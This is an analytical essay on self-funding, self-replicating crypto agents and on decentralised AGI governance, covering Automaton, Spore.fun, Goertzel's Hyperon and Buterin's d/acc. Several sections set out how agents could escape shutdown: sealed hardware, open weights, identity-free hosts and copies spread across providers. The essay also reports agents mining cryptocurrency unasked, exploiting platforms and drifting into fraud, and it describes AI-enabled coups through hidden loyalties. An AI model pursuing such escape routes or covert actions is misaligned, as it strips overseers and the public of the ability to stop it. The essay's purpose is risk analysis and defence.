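Average earnings could still be a poor guide to the danger, because only profitable agents can copy themselves, and one good business would be enough to start the process. If 999 agents out of 1,000 went broke but the last one and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be 1,024 of them after ten months. In practice the copies would compete for the same customers or trades, which would slow their growth, perhaps to zero.

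### Building in the open

Wen argues for openness on safety grounds. He expects AI agents eventually to outnumber people, and thinks it better to develop them in public than behind closed doors. If agents waste money or exploit websites, the public can learn about it while the agents are still weak. Bankless also reports a defence by Nader Dabit, a software developer, who argued that cryptocurrency has always advanced through people building strange things before anyone understood their importance.

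Because Automaton was public, outsiders could read its code and a user could publish its poor results. But the public code is only a template. Each agent then edits its own copy and may keep its strategy secret, and Conway Research promises only the agent's creator the right to audit those changes. Publishing the template also makes it easier for other people to launch agents, including people who will not report what they find.

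Buterin replied to Wen on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." According to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning that an agent can do more before a person sees the results and corrects it. He thought this currently produced low-quality output that solved nobody's problems, and would raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome" once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous.

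Buterin also argued that Automaton was not sovereign because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* quotes him accusing Wen of encouraging the belief that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored". EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* similarly argues that attaching a wallet to a centralised model doesn't decentralise it.

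Both criticisms seem right, but fixing one problem would make the other worse. Wen could answer the complaint about OpenAI and Anthropic by moving Automaton to an open-weight model on independent servers. That would make his description of it more accurate but remove some of the best ways to stop an agent that was doing harm. Automaton's dependence on large companies was therefore one of its better features for anyone worried about the feedback distance.

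### Why a wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous

According to Allen and colleagues, a common misconception about AI and cryptocurrency is that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. A wallet provides neither intelligence autonomy (acting on one's own judgement) nor execution autonomy (resistance to shutdown). Giving an agent a million dollars does not improve its decisions, and if somebody unplugs its only server, the agent stops even though its money remains on the blockchain.

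The wallet lets the agent pay without waiting for a person to approve each purchase. Banks and card companies also offer payment systems that software can use, so this doesn't require a blockchain. A blockchain payment is harder for a third party to block, which matters mainly when somebody is trying to stop the agent.

Allen and colleagues worry about agents that would combine an AI model's judgement with the Tornado Cash pools' resistance to shutdown. Their survey cites tests in which AI models could copy themselves on a single machine but could not spread to outside servers without help, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks. Conway Cloud, which rents servers to Automaton agents, requires no human account or identity check, so it removes that obstacle for any agent that can pay.

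*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) explores a simpler version of the same idea, a network of file-sharing servers that rent more servers with Bitcoin. A person starts the first server, and later ones inherit its economic settings. The project ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server rental market, so the servers did not have to compete for real customers. Still, the project suggests that an agent with a simple, profitable business may not need great intelligence to spread.

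### Sealed computers and Spore.fun

On an ordinary server, the administrator can read the agent's files, copy its wallet key and take its money. A trusted execution environment prevents this by running the agent in a sealed part of the processor, whose contents even the machine's owner is not meant to read or change. The chip can also issue a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the exact program running inside, so people elsewhere can check it before they deal with the agent.

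An agent in such an environment can create its wallet key there and never reveal it. According to Hu and Fangting, nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can then extract the key, inspect the agent's internal state or authorise a payment in its place.

Spore.fun, launched in 2024, applied this to a population of agents. Each had its own wallet and social-media account and issued a cryptocurrency to pay its costs. Successful agents produced successors, while others ran out of money and disappeared. Hu and Fangting cite a study of the system that found agents exploiting quirks of the platform and descendants diverging in behaviour, partly through exposure to social media. So the agents changed in ways nobody had specifically chosen. But Qu and colleagues point out that projects like this mostly depend on a single source of income, selling joke cryptocurrencies, and that a change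 in a platform's policy could end that income.

Sealing has legitimate uses. If an agent manages money for a hundred investors, they have good reason to want proof that the person who launched it can't take the money. If they can inspect the code, they could also check that it contains a spending limit or a way for them to vote to stop the agent. But sealing protects whatever the designer put in the program, so it can make either a stop command or an instruction to ignore stop commands hard to remove.

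Sealing the machine also doesn't keep it running, because the server's owner can cut the power without being able to read anything inside. Whoever launched the agent loses control when the agent pays its own bills to a host they don't own. The agent becomes even harder to stop if another sealed machine can recover the key and take over.

The seal may fail. Users have to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and attackers may find flaws in the hardware. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which the machine's owner interrupts the program and restarts it from an earlier saved state, so the program loses what it has learned since then. A government might be able to use such weaknesses to act against a dangerous agent, but thieves could also use them to attack honest agents.

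### Who could cut an agent off

Every agent needs a model, somewhere to run, money and a connection to the outside world. The table lists who controls each of these and how an agent might escape that control.

| What the agent needs | Who could cut it off | What would weaken that control |
|---|---|---|
| A model | The provider of a closed model | Open weights that many hosts can run |
| Computing | The company that rents out the server | Copies on other companies' servers |
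| Money | Stablecoin issuers and exchanges | Currencies that nobody can freeze |
| Network access | Internet companies, and the sites where it finds work | Other internet companies and sites |

Automaton was weak on the first two counts because Conway Cloud supplied both the servers and access to the models. Wen wrote that he had bought more servers for it himself. If he had switched them off, any agent without a copy elsewhere would have stopped, however much money it had.

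The model is the most useful place to intervene, because an agent cannot make decisions without one. The provider of a closed model can check an agent's requests for signs of fraud or hacking and refuse to answer them. If the requests come through a reseller such as Conway, the provider may not know which agent sent them, but it can demand that the reseller act, or it can cut the reseller off.

An agent that loses access to one provider can switch to another. Conway Cloud offered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as well as Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. An agent cut off from the American models could have moved to Kimi, as long as it could still reach a host.

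Open weights remove the developer's ability to switch a model off, but running a large model independently is expensive. Kimi K3 needs at least as much hardware as one Covenant-72B participant did. At about $50 an hour, that would cost $1,200 a day, about 40 times the samiopenlife agent's budget. An agent on a small budget would have to use a hosting company that shares the model among its customers, and that company could refuse its requests. But at least seven companies sell access to K3, and all of them would have to refuse to cut off the agent's access.

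This protection will weaken as smaller models improve. Once a model that fits on one cheap server can operate a profitable business, an agent will be able to run its own copy. Hosts could still shut the server down, but they would have to find it among their other customers' servers without a model provider to report suspicious requests.

### Four stages of independence

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that can keep itself running without ongoing human involvement. They describe four levels leading to that point.

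| Level | What the agent can do | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down its server |
| 3. Replicating | Start copies with other hosts | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Also change its methods and code when conditions change | Probably only several parties acting together |

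Automaton's publicity described something like level 4. The software has functions for copying and editing itself, but on the reported results it belongs at level 1 because people were paying for it. Copying itself would only make an agent without income run out of money sooner.

At level 3, a family of agents can survive if its members start new copies faster than others shut them down. Suppose that, on average, each copy starts a new one every 10 days and lasts 20 days before a host removes it. If these events are independent, a family that begins with one copy still has a 50% chance of dying out. With ten copies, the chance falls to about 0.1%, so removing an agent early is much more effective than trying to remove its copies later.

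Assuming that each copy is shut down independently makes the agents look harder to stop than they are. If every copy uses the same model provider, that provider can stop all of them at once. If they share a wallet of stablecoins, the issuer can do the same by freezing it. To avoid all such shared weaknesses, the copies need different hosts, models and sources of money, which makes the agent more complicated and probably less profitable.

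Wallet design also affects whether a person stays in control. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to prefer either a wallet they share with their agents or a share of each agent's profits. A shared wallet lets the developer stop the agents by withdrawing the money. Profit-sharing doesn't necessarily let the developer stop them, but the payments could help investigators find out who is benefiting. The hardest case is an agent that keeps everything it earns, which somebody might launch as an experiment or out of ideology.

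Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They argue that companies and governments can make them rarer but cannot prevent them entirely, since an agent can move between countries and providers. That seems right. Making such agents rarer, like the sanctions on Tornado Cash, would help against fraud but much less against a catastrophe that a single agent could cause.

### Harms when agents hold money

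Some agents have already caused trouble without planning to escape control. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone $450,000 in cryptocurrency instead of the intended tip of about $100. Another agent, AIxbt, lost about $100,000 in ether after an attacker covertly gave it a command. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections and begun mining cryptocurrency without being asked.

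A person could make the first two mistakes as well, but a bank might stop or reverse the payment. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains make harm by agents harder to stop, because no bank handles the payments, and harder to trace, because accounts don't carry their owners' names. An investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or an agent controls an account.

They also worry that agents could recruit people. Criminals often don't trust one another to pay, but a smart contract can pay a reward automatically. An agent could use one to attract accomplices who never learn that they are working for a machine. The contract would need a way to verify that the crime had happened. Allen and colleagues suggest that AI services which check news reports for smart contracts should check each contract's purpose and refuse suspicious requests, though a criminal could set up a service that never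 refuses.

Marino and Juels answer the objection that these are familiar cryptocurrency crimes with a new perpetrator. They say agents can work at a much larger scale and may pursue goals their owners never intended. Qu and colleagues suggest, for example, that an agent told to maximise income might begin with honest work and drift into spam or fraud because they pay better. They think better alignment, meaning training that makes a model respect legal and ethical limits, would make this less likely but wouldn't rule it out. Arresting the person who launched an agent also may not stop it, whereas an arrest usually stops a human fraudster.

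### Who is responsible

Hu and Fangting restate an argument from Hu and Rong's *Sovereign Agents* (2026) that running an agent on decentralised infrastructure spreads responsibility over so many parties that none clearly bears it. The model's developer did not choose the agent's task. The chip's manufacturer cannot see inside the sealed environment, and the companies renting out computing may not know what their customers are running. People who hold the agent's cryptocurrency may profit from it without being able to direct it.

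The person who launched an agent, who seems the obvious one to hold responsible, may be anonymous or dead. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent does not stop when its owner dies or loses the keys. Even an agent that runs out of money may only be dormant, because anybody could top up its wallet years later and restart it.

One remedy, explored in a fictional scenario, is a 2035 Ethereum standard that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. Criminals respond by falsely reporting owners as dead, and the standard then needs more officials to check the reports. Finally, an agent hires people to pass identity checks for it and registers a fictitious human as its owner. Because the scenario is fictional, it provides no evidence of how often such things would happen. But it identifies a real weakness in any ownership rule, which can be only as reliable as the system for checking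 that the owner exists.

Qu and colleagues consider letting courts treat an agent as a limited legal person, similar to a company. A victim could then sue the agent, and a court could order it to pay from its own funds. The agent might also have to carry insurance. But people could launch harmful agents and let the agents take the blame, so Qu and colleagues would also keep people liable if they help launch an agent or benefit from it, especially if they leave out required safeguards.

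This seems the better approach, because the launcher still has full control at launch. A law could require a deposit or insurance before launch, large enough to compensate victims if the launcher later disappears. Anonymous launchers would ignore it, but hosts and model providers could refuse to serve uninsured agents. Responsibility for Automaton itself was fairly clear, since Wen had put his name to it, Conway ran the servers, and each agent's settings recorded its creator's address.

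### Limits on spending and services

Allen and colleagues point out that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and that an anonymous owner can start again with a new agent. They favour limits that take effect before or during the harm. A smart contract can cap how much an agent spends in a day, and a circuit breaker can suspend its wallet if payments suddenly speed up. A $1,000 limit would have prevented nearly all of Lobstar Wilde's loss.

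Marino and Juels add wallets that need a person's signature as well as the agent's, and payments that the owner can reverse for a short time. They warn that an agent might learn to persuade people to approve whatever it asks for. A person who has to approve hundreds of small payments a day would probably stop reading the requests anyway, so it makes sense to require approval only for large or unusual payments.

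These limits work well for owners who want them, but they do little about a person who deliberately launches an agent without them. In that case, the services that agents use have to provide the controls. Stablecoin issuers can freeze an agent's balance, as Circle and Tether did with money stolen from Binance. Exchanges can check who is turning an agent's earnings into ordinary money, though an agent that can buy everything it needs with cryptocurrency may never use an exchange.

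Hosts are probably more important, because an agent has to run somewhere. Qu and colleagues suggest that hosts watch for unusual patterns of automated renting, such as one customer's servers repeatedly opening new accounts and renting more servers. A host could also ask for a responsible person's identity before renting out large amounts of computing. This would be little trouble for ordinary businesses, since most already give their names and pay by card, but it would reduce privacy for people with good reasons to hide from a government. Most of them would be unaffected if the check applied only above a set amount of computing.

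Marino and Juels also propose testing agents before release for their ability to acquire money and copy themselves, even if their developers never meant to give them a wallet. Such tests would be most useful for open-weight models. If a closed model turns out to be good at supporting itself, its provider can start refusing requests to do so, but the developer of an open model has to find out before publishing the weights.

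## Ben Goertzel's case for decentralised AGI

In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Ben Goertzel argues that the safest way to build very advanced AI is on a network that nobody owns. Goertzel is a computer scientist who founded SingularityNET, a project that combines AI with blockchains. Unlike many defenders of openness, he thinks it would be dangerous to give everyone a copy of such a system, so he wants everyone to share a single one that nobody can copy. The idea is ingenious but mostly untested, and it would remove some of the protections that people usually want from decentralisation.

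Goertzel helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can learn and perform roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. It has no agreed test. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well an AI works out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. For safety, whether a system is called AGI matters less than whether it could help a small group overpower everyone else or one person cause a catastrophe.

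### The danger of too few holders

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and they can refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this check on a leader's power. A leader could replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty, which each generation would build into the next until the military was using models that had it. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a coup. Forethought thinks such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, though only with AI much more capable than any available in 2025.

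The best argument for having many holders is that rivals with similar abilities could stop such a takeover. Suppose each holder of a powerful AI system has a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power with it. If there is only one holder, nobody can resist, so the yearly chance of a takeover is 1%. With five independent holders whose systems are equally strong, three would have to conspire to overpower the others, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. But the chance that at least one of the five tries to seize power rises to nearly 5%. Having more holders is therefore safer if the others can defeat a rogue holder, but more dangerous if a single holder can start a pandemic.

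Forethought accordingly recommends sharing different abilities with different people, which doesn't require giving a dangerous model to the public. It would make AI that is good at strategy widely available, but give hacking abilities first to those who secure critical systems. Several government bodies would oversee AI that can develop weapons, without sharing it widely. Employees and outside auditors would get access to AI that can do AI research, so they could check it for hidden loyalties. Governments would also buy military AI from several companies and avoid merging AI development into a single project unless they had to do so to reduce other risks.

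*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) starts from a similar fear but favours more openness. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that suggested licensing the most advanced models. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is. Regulators who insisted on safety would therefore have to confine the public to a restricted service, while a few insiders kept the full model. He expects that anyone else who wanted power would train their own model, for perhaps $100 million, or steal one, which would leave the most powerful technology in the world with big companies, governments and thieves.

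Howard compares this to societies that restricted education and the vote because elites didn't trust ordinary people. During the Enlightenment, societies took the risk of trusting them, and he thinks it worked out well. He would allow powerful open-source models, hold people liable for harmful uses, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

The comparison with voting is weaker than it looks, because the majority normally outvotes a malicious voter but can't overrule a malicious user of an AI model. Liability also does little to deter someone who expects to die or doesn't care about prison. Howard's suggestion of securing dangerous equipment is more convincing. He points out that if desktop DNA printers could make a pathogen, securing all of them would be easier and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. Securing such equipment would help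 whether models were open or closed.

Howard also thought society had plenty of time, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, but this argument is much less convincing now than when the essay was published.

### Goertzel's seven questions

Goertzel starts from the premise that AI already helps to build better AI, and that this process could speed up until people lose control of it. He criticises how Anthropic and OpenAI have responded. Anthropic wants the ability to slow or pause development, with each leading developer able to check that the others have stopped. OpenAI wants the United States to lead and wants defensive abilities to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel replies that a pause can't be enforced if AGI can run on ordinary hardware, and that whoever holds a model's weights can train away its preference for defence.

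Goertzel's goal is "acatastrophe", meaning that AI never destroys humanity or does it terrible harm. He doesn't require AI to share human values. He argues that the safest way to achieve acatastrophe depends on seven questions, or "hinges". The table gives his answers for the system he is building.

| Question | Goertzel's answer for his system | Support he offers |
|---|---|---|
| Does AGI need huge computers that governments can monitor? | No, scattered ordinary machines will do | The learning methods suit such machines, but nobody has built AGI with them |
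| Can people see what the AI is doing? | Yes, they can read its chains of reasoning | The design of its logic software |
| Will it improve gradually or suddenly? | Nobody knows, but people could follow the changes | It improves by proposing and testing readable programs |
| Can someone run a copy alone? | They can copy the code but not the live network | An argument about shared knowledge, and the encryption scheme in Part 2 |
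| Will the network stay ahead of breakaway copies? | Yes, because it improves faster as more people join | No measurements |
| Does an early lead help attackers or defenders? | Many participants can find and fix problems quickly, though perhaps not in biology | A comparison with the immune system |
| Will those in charge be well-meaning and competent? | A broad membership will serve the public better than a company or state | Planned voting rules and limits on collective power |

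The system is called Hyperon. It combines neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, with logical reasoning and with methods that generate many small programs and keep the ones that work best. All three use a common store of knowledge. SingularityNET is still rolling out ASI Chain, a blockchain meant to let Hyperon run on machines around the world with no central owner.

Readable reasoning would be an advantage over language models, whose goals researchers mostly have to infer from behaviour. But Hyperon also contains neural networks, which are no easier to read than those in other systems. Even a purely logical argument would be hard for a person to check if it ran to a million steps.

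The claim about hardware has a bigger problem because it assumes that Goertzel's project, or one like it, will succeed. He writes that his system, Hyperon, would eliminate the need for giant computers, and then treats their disappearance as a fact that leaves no choice but decentralisation. The strongest models still come from companies with enormous data centres, and decentralised training runs remain far smaller. If Hyperon failed, governments would still have large computers to monitor.

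Goertzel's answers on hardware and breakaway copies are also in tension. If AGI can run on ordinary machines, a small group can afford to run its own copy. The full network then has to rely on its size to stay ahead of such copies, which might work if participants keep contributing useful data and ideas. But large networks also waste effort on coordination, and Goertzel gives no evidence about which effect would be stronger.

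Goertzel also has not solved the problem of who governs the network. He acknowledges that rich participants distort open projects and that large token holders can capture votes. ASI Chain is supposed to prevent this by giving weight to participants' reputations and limiting what the majority can do. These aims are sensible, but he calls them design goals and says his team has no fully proven solution.

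Goertzel has a stake in decentralised AGI and admits to having "my own horse in the AGI race". SingularityNET promotes ASI Chain alongside other products, including an early version of Omega Hive, which offers teams of AI agents that users can direct and inspect. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel adds that the network's main creators would have special advantages at first and could make money from them. His interest is a good reason to want tests by people outside the project, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. He reports that his own agents have shown a "remarkable ability" to improve their code, but gives no results that others could compare with those of rival systems.

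### Making the network hard to copy

Goertzel acknowledges the main weakness in his case, which is that someone could copy part of the shared AI and retrain it to replace its beneficial goals with selfish or violent ones. This is also the usual objection to open weights. Part 2 describes his remedy, which he calls cryptographic laterality.

It relies on making the whole network much more capable than any part that someone could steal. In simplified form, the condition is:

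Fork(*W*) < *θ* < Cap(*W*)

Here *W* is the live network, Cap(*W*) is what it can do, and Fork(*W*) is the most that an attacker with a given budget and time could extract or rebuild. The danger line, *θ*, is the level of ability at which a detached copy could contribute to a catastrophe.

Goertzel thinks the best place to create this gap is the part of Hyperon that decides which step of reasoning to take next. A logic program can take an enormous number of valid steps, most of them useless. Hyperon would learn from experience which ones tend to help. Lessons from biology, finance and other subjects would combine into general skills that a copy trained on one subject would lack.

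The network would use secret sharing to stop someone from stealing those skills. This technique splits information into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. For example, the number 42 can be split into 17, −60 and 85, which add up to 42. If the pieces are chosen at random, someone who sees only two of them learns nothing about the total. A related technique, secure multiparty computation, lets computers calculate with such pieces without combining them. Three colleagues could use it to find their average salary without revealing what any of them earns.

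In the same way, Hyperon's machines would jointly calculate the next reasoning step and reveal only that step. The complete decision-making program would never exist on any one machine, so there would be no file to steal. A harmless question might need no special approval, but one that drew on biology, chemistry and security might need approval from trusted machines in each field and from a governance group. This kind of joint calculation is slow, so Hyperon would do most of its work without it.

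The cryptography is the most reliable part of the plan, since researchers have studied secret sharing for decades. Whether the dangerous abilities would stay inside the protected part is much less certain. Goertzel says his approach needn't make the AI less capable, because there are many good ways to control reasoning and he can pick one that is hard to steal. But that variety could also let an attacker pick one that is easy to run alone. Large parts of the software and knowledge would be public, so the attacker would mainly need computing power and enough experience to train a replacement. That could take a long time, but an attacker interested only in pathogens wouldn't need to match the network in finance or fly genetics.

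Goertzel lists other gaps. An attacker could ask the network many questions and train an imitation on its answers, which he calls the real remaining attack. He would limit the number of questions and watch for suspicious patterns. Someone could also register many fake participants to get a request approved, and carelessness with a single log file could expose the protected program. The network would be easier to copy early on, before it had built up much shared experience. The scheme alone does not stop approved participants from misusing the network.

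Members of Goertzel's network who thought its leaders had become corrupt could leave, but they couldn't take its most valuable abilities with them, whereas people who disagreed with Ethereum's reversal of the DAO theft could keep running the old chain. The encryption would also hide the part of the system that steers its reasoning, although Part 1 presents readable reasoning as a main safety advantage. Goertzel proposes audits, human review and proofs that reveal selected information, which might restore some of that visibility. As on a blockchain, participants would have to cooperate to do anything dangerous, but anyone who gained control of enough participants would control the most powerful part of the system.

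### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives a reason to doubt that any free network could contain every danger. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one so far mainly through luck.

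Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could try to keep the method secret, but others would rediscover it. Governments could ban glass, but pieces of it would be everywhere. Nearly everyone would be horrified by the idea of destroying a city, but among billions of people a few hundred would probably do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

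The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless countries become much better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

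The amount of harm each attack can do matters as much as how easy the attack is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, one successful group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the overall risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because for many of them the remaining half would still be more than enough to cause catastrophe.

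The most general protection Bostrom describes is constant surveillance of everyone, combined with strong global governance. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an online essay about his ideas, stresses that Bostrom considers such surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone.

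### When everyone means well

Bostrom's nuclear example involves people who want to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that having many holders can be dangerous even if all of them want to help. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin thought a few could do little harm and imported some from England. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

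The calculation is similar to the earlier one for misuse, except that people cause harm by mistake rather than on purpose. Suppose an action would do 1 unit of harm, and each person's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 unit. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the action would help. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four people and 97% with twenty.

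The same problem could affect the release of AI models. If twenty developers each had a model that was slightly too dangerous to publish, the most optimistic would probably publish it, even if none of them cared about money or fame. Bostrom and colleagues suggest people in this position share information, hold a vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Goertzel's network has an advantage over open weights here, because a rule requiring several groups to approve a dangerous request would stop one overconfident member from acting.

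Requiring everyone's agreement would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic member could block something useful. If the network had to vote unanimously to shut down a harmful agent, one mistaken participant could keep it running.

There is also a serious objection to too much deference. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such people may have done more good than harm overall, partly because societies were often too obedient, but add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Ellsberg's example still gives little support to releasing a dangerous model, because if he had misjudged the papers,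 the damage would probably have been much smaller than that of a pandemic.

### Whether good AIs could restrain a bad one

Howard and Goertzel both expect the well-meaning majority to use AI to protect itself. Howard imagines the world's leading experts in computer security and biological weapons working with the best models and sharing what they learn. That is a reasonable hope for many threats, but it depends on defenders having comparable resources, noticing an attack in time and containing the damage.

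Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal resources. A criminal group can use all its computers to attack one hospital that has a small security team and old equipment. Across society, defenders probably have far more money and computing power, but they have to protect many targets, while an attacker can choose one. Goertzel acknowledges that an attacker may need only a temporary lead in one field, while defenders need to be strong in all of them. He imagines terrorists using an AI a tenth as capable as the global network to make a pathogen, then hiding in a bunker while it spreads.

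Attacks are hard to detect when people can run models privately. Good AIs can watch public networks, but they can't see what someone is planning on a computer at home. They might notice suspicious orders for DNA or chemicals if the suppliers check. Defenders could also miss an attack because their AIs share a blind spot, which is likely if most of them come from the same base model. Many copies of one model would therefore protect much less well than the same number of independent AIs.

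Even very good detection may not be enough. If defenders stop 99% of attempts, there is still a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. That may be tolerable for fraud but not for a contagious pathogen, and Goertzel agrees that even the fastest response can't recall a released pathogen.

Mutual restraint should therefore work best against attacks that take time, need a lot of resources and leave visible traces. A coup fits that description quite well, because the plotters have to seize buildings, control communications and defeat the army, and rivals with good AI could expose the plan or resist it. So Forethought can be right that having several holders of advanced AI makes coups harder, even if Bostrom is right that having too many makes mass destruction easier.

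### If the centre is captured

A company can switch off a closed model only if the people in charge want to, so central control is not always reversible. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks because the government that imposed it also lifted it. Someone who had seized control with AI would have no reason to give up the system that kept them in power.

Past dictatorships have often ended when soldiers changed sides, officials stopped cooperating or the ruler died. Forethought argues that AI could prevent the first two by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse. Coup leaders could also leave AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future, so their rule might not end with their deaths. If the country they controlled had a large enough lead in AI, they could effectively take over the rest of the world.

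Bostrom makes a similar concession about global governance, which he considers as a remedy. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. Surveillance that can detect people making pathogens would also expose anyone organising an opposition.

Both approaches can lead to mistakes that can't be corrected. But some central controls give much less power to whoever captures them. A dictator who took over a system for screening DNA orders could obstruct biologists and perhaps help a favoured laboratory, but couldn't use it to watch every citizen or command an army. Where such a narrow control can prevent most of the harm, it is much safer than giving one government exclusive control of the most powerful AI.

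## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for decentralised defence and a shared pause

Vitalik Buterin also wants to avoid giving anyone exclusive control of powerful AI. Goertzel relies on a shared AI network to keep people safe, whereas Buterin wants faster progress on defensive technologies, such as systems that clean indoor air and software that is harder to hack, which protect people no matter who holds the dangerous AI. If AI advances too quickly for these defences to keep up, he would accept a worldwide system for switching off most large-scale computing for a year or two. Several of the defensive technologies work well against today's threats. The shutdown system would be hard to use unfairly, but the governments whose agreement matters most have strong reasons to refuse.

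### From techno-optimism to d/acc

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) in response to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress driven by markets. Buterin agreed that delaying progress does serious harm, and pointed to a chart of life expectancy over the past century on which even the world wars look small beside the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. But he argued that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that AI differs fundamentally from other technologies and calls for unusual care. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the argument had too many plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

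Buterin had recently run polls on three platforms asking whether people would rather let one party monopolise a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, or delay it by ten years. A large majority chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. The respondents were probably mostly his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion. His later proposals follow the same preference.

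Buterin called his programme d/acc, for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. CryptoRank quotes him as wanting technologies that "shift the offense/defense balance toward defense" without giving central authorities more power. In January 2025 he developed the idea in *d/acc: one year later*, which ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik's new article* (2025). He argues that free societies do well where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, and that when attack is easy, people either fight until the strongest party rules or accept a protector who may never give up power.

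Buterin also considers what happens if people drop one part of the programme. Decentralisation without defence makes dictatorship less likely but leaves a constant risk of disaster. Centralised defence could lead to the kind of universal surveillance Bostrom describes, and the central authority may itself make serious mistakes. Buterin cites the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that Covid spread through the air. Slowing all technology would sacrifice enormous benefits and reward whoever cheated, although he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far.

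Most of d/acc reduces *H*, the harm from each misuse in the earlier formula, so it is useful even after a developer has published a dangerous model, when it is too late to do much to limit the number of holders.

### Three defences

In biology, Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, after wastewater monitoring has helped contain two earlier ones. Pocket air testers warn people when the virus is nearby, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can soon make a vaccine from open-source instructions. About 60% of people follow basic precautions, and the outbreak fades within two months.

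Imperfect measures can achieve this because their effects multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number, and 60% of people take precautions that cut their transmission by 60%, each case leads to 3 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.96 new ones, so the outbreak shrinks. If the pathogen were twice as contagious, each case would lead to 1.92 new ones and the outbreak would grow.

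There is evidence that cleaner air reduces infection. Researchers compared more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region during the 2021–22 school year and found that pupils in the few hundred rooms with mechanical ventilation were roughly three quarters less likely to catch Covid. Those schools may have differed in other ways, so ventilation may not explain the whole reduction. A school can install ventilation without asking any central authority, and it works against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet.

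One of Buterin's examples for cybersecurity is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In the 2010s the US defence research agency DARPA gave professional hackers access to one part of the computer on an unmanned helicopter. A small verified program separated that part from the flight controls, and the hackers could not get past it. A proof does not help if the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password. Verification is also slow, and that program of about 9,000 lines took some 20 person-years. AI should greatly reduce this labour. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, writes that AI went from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

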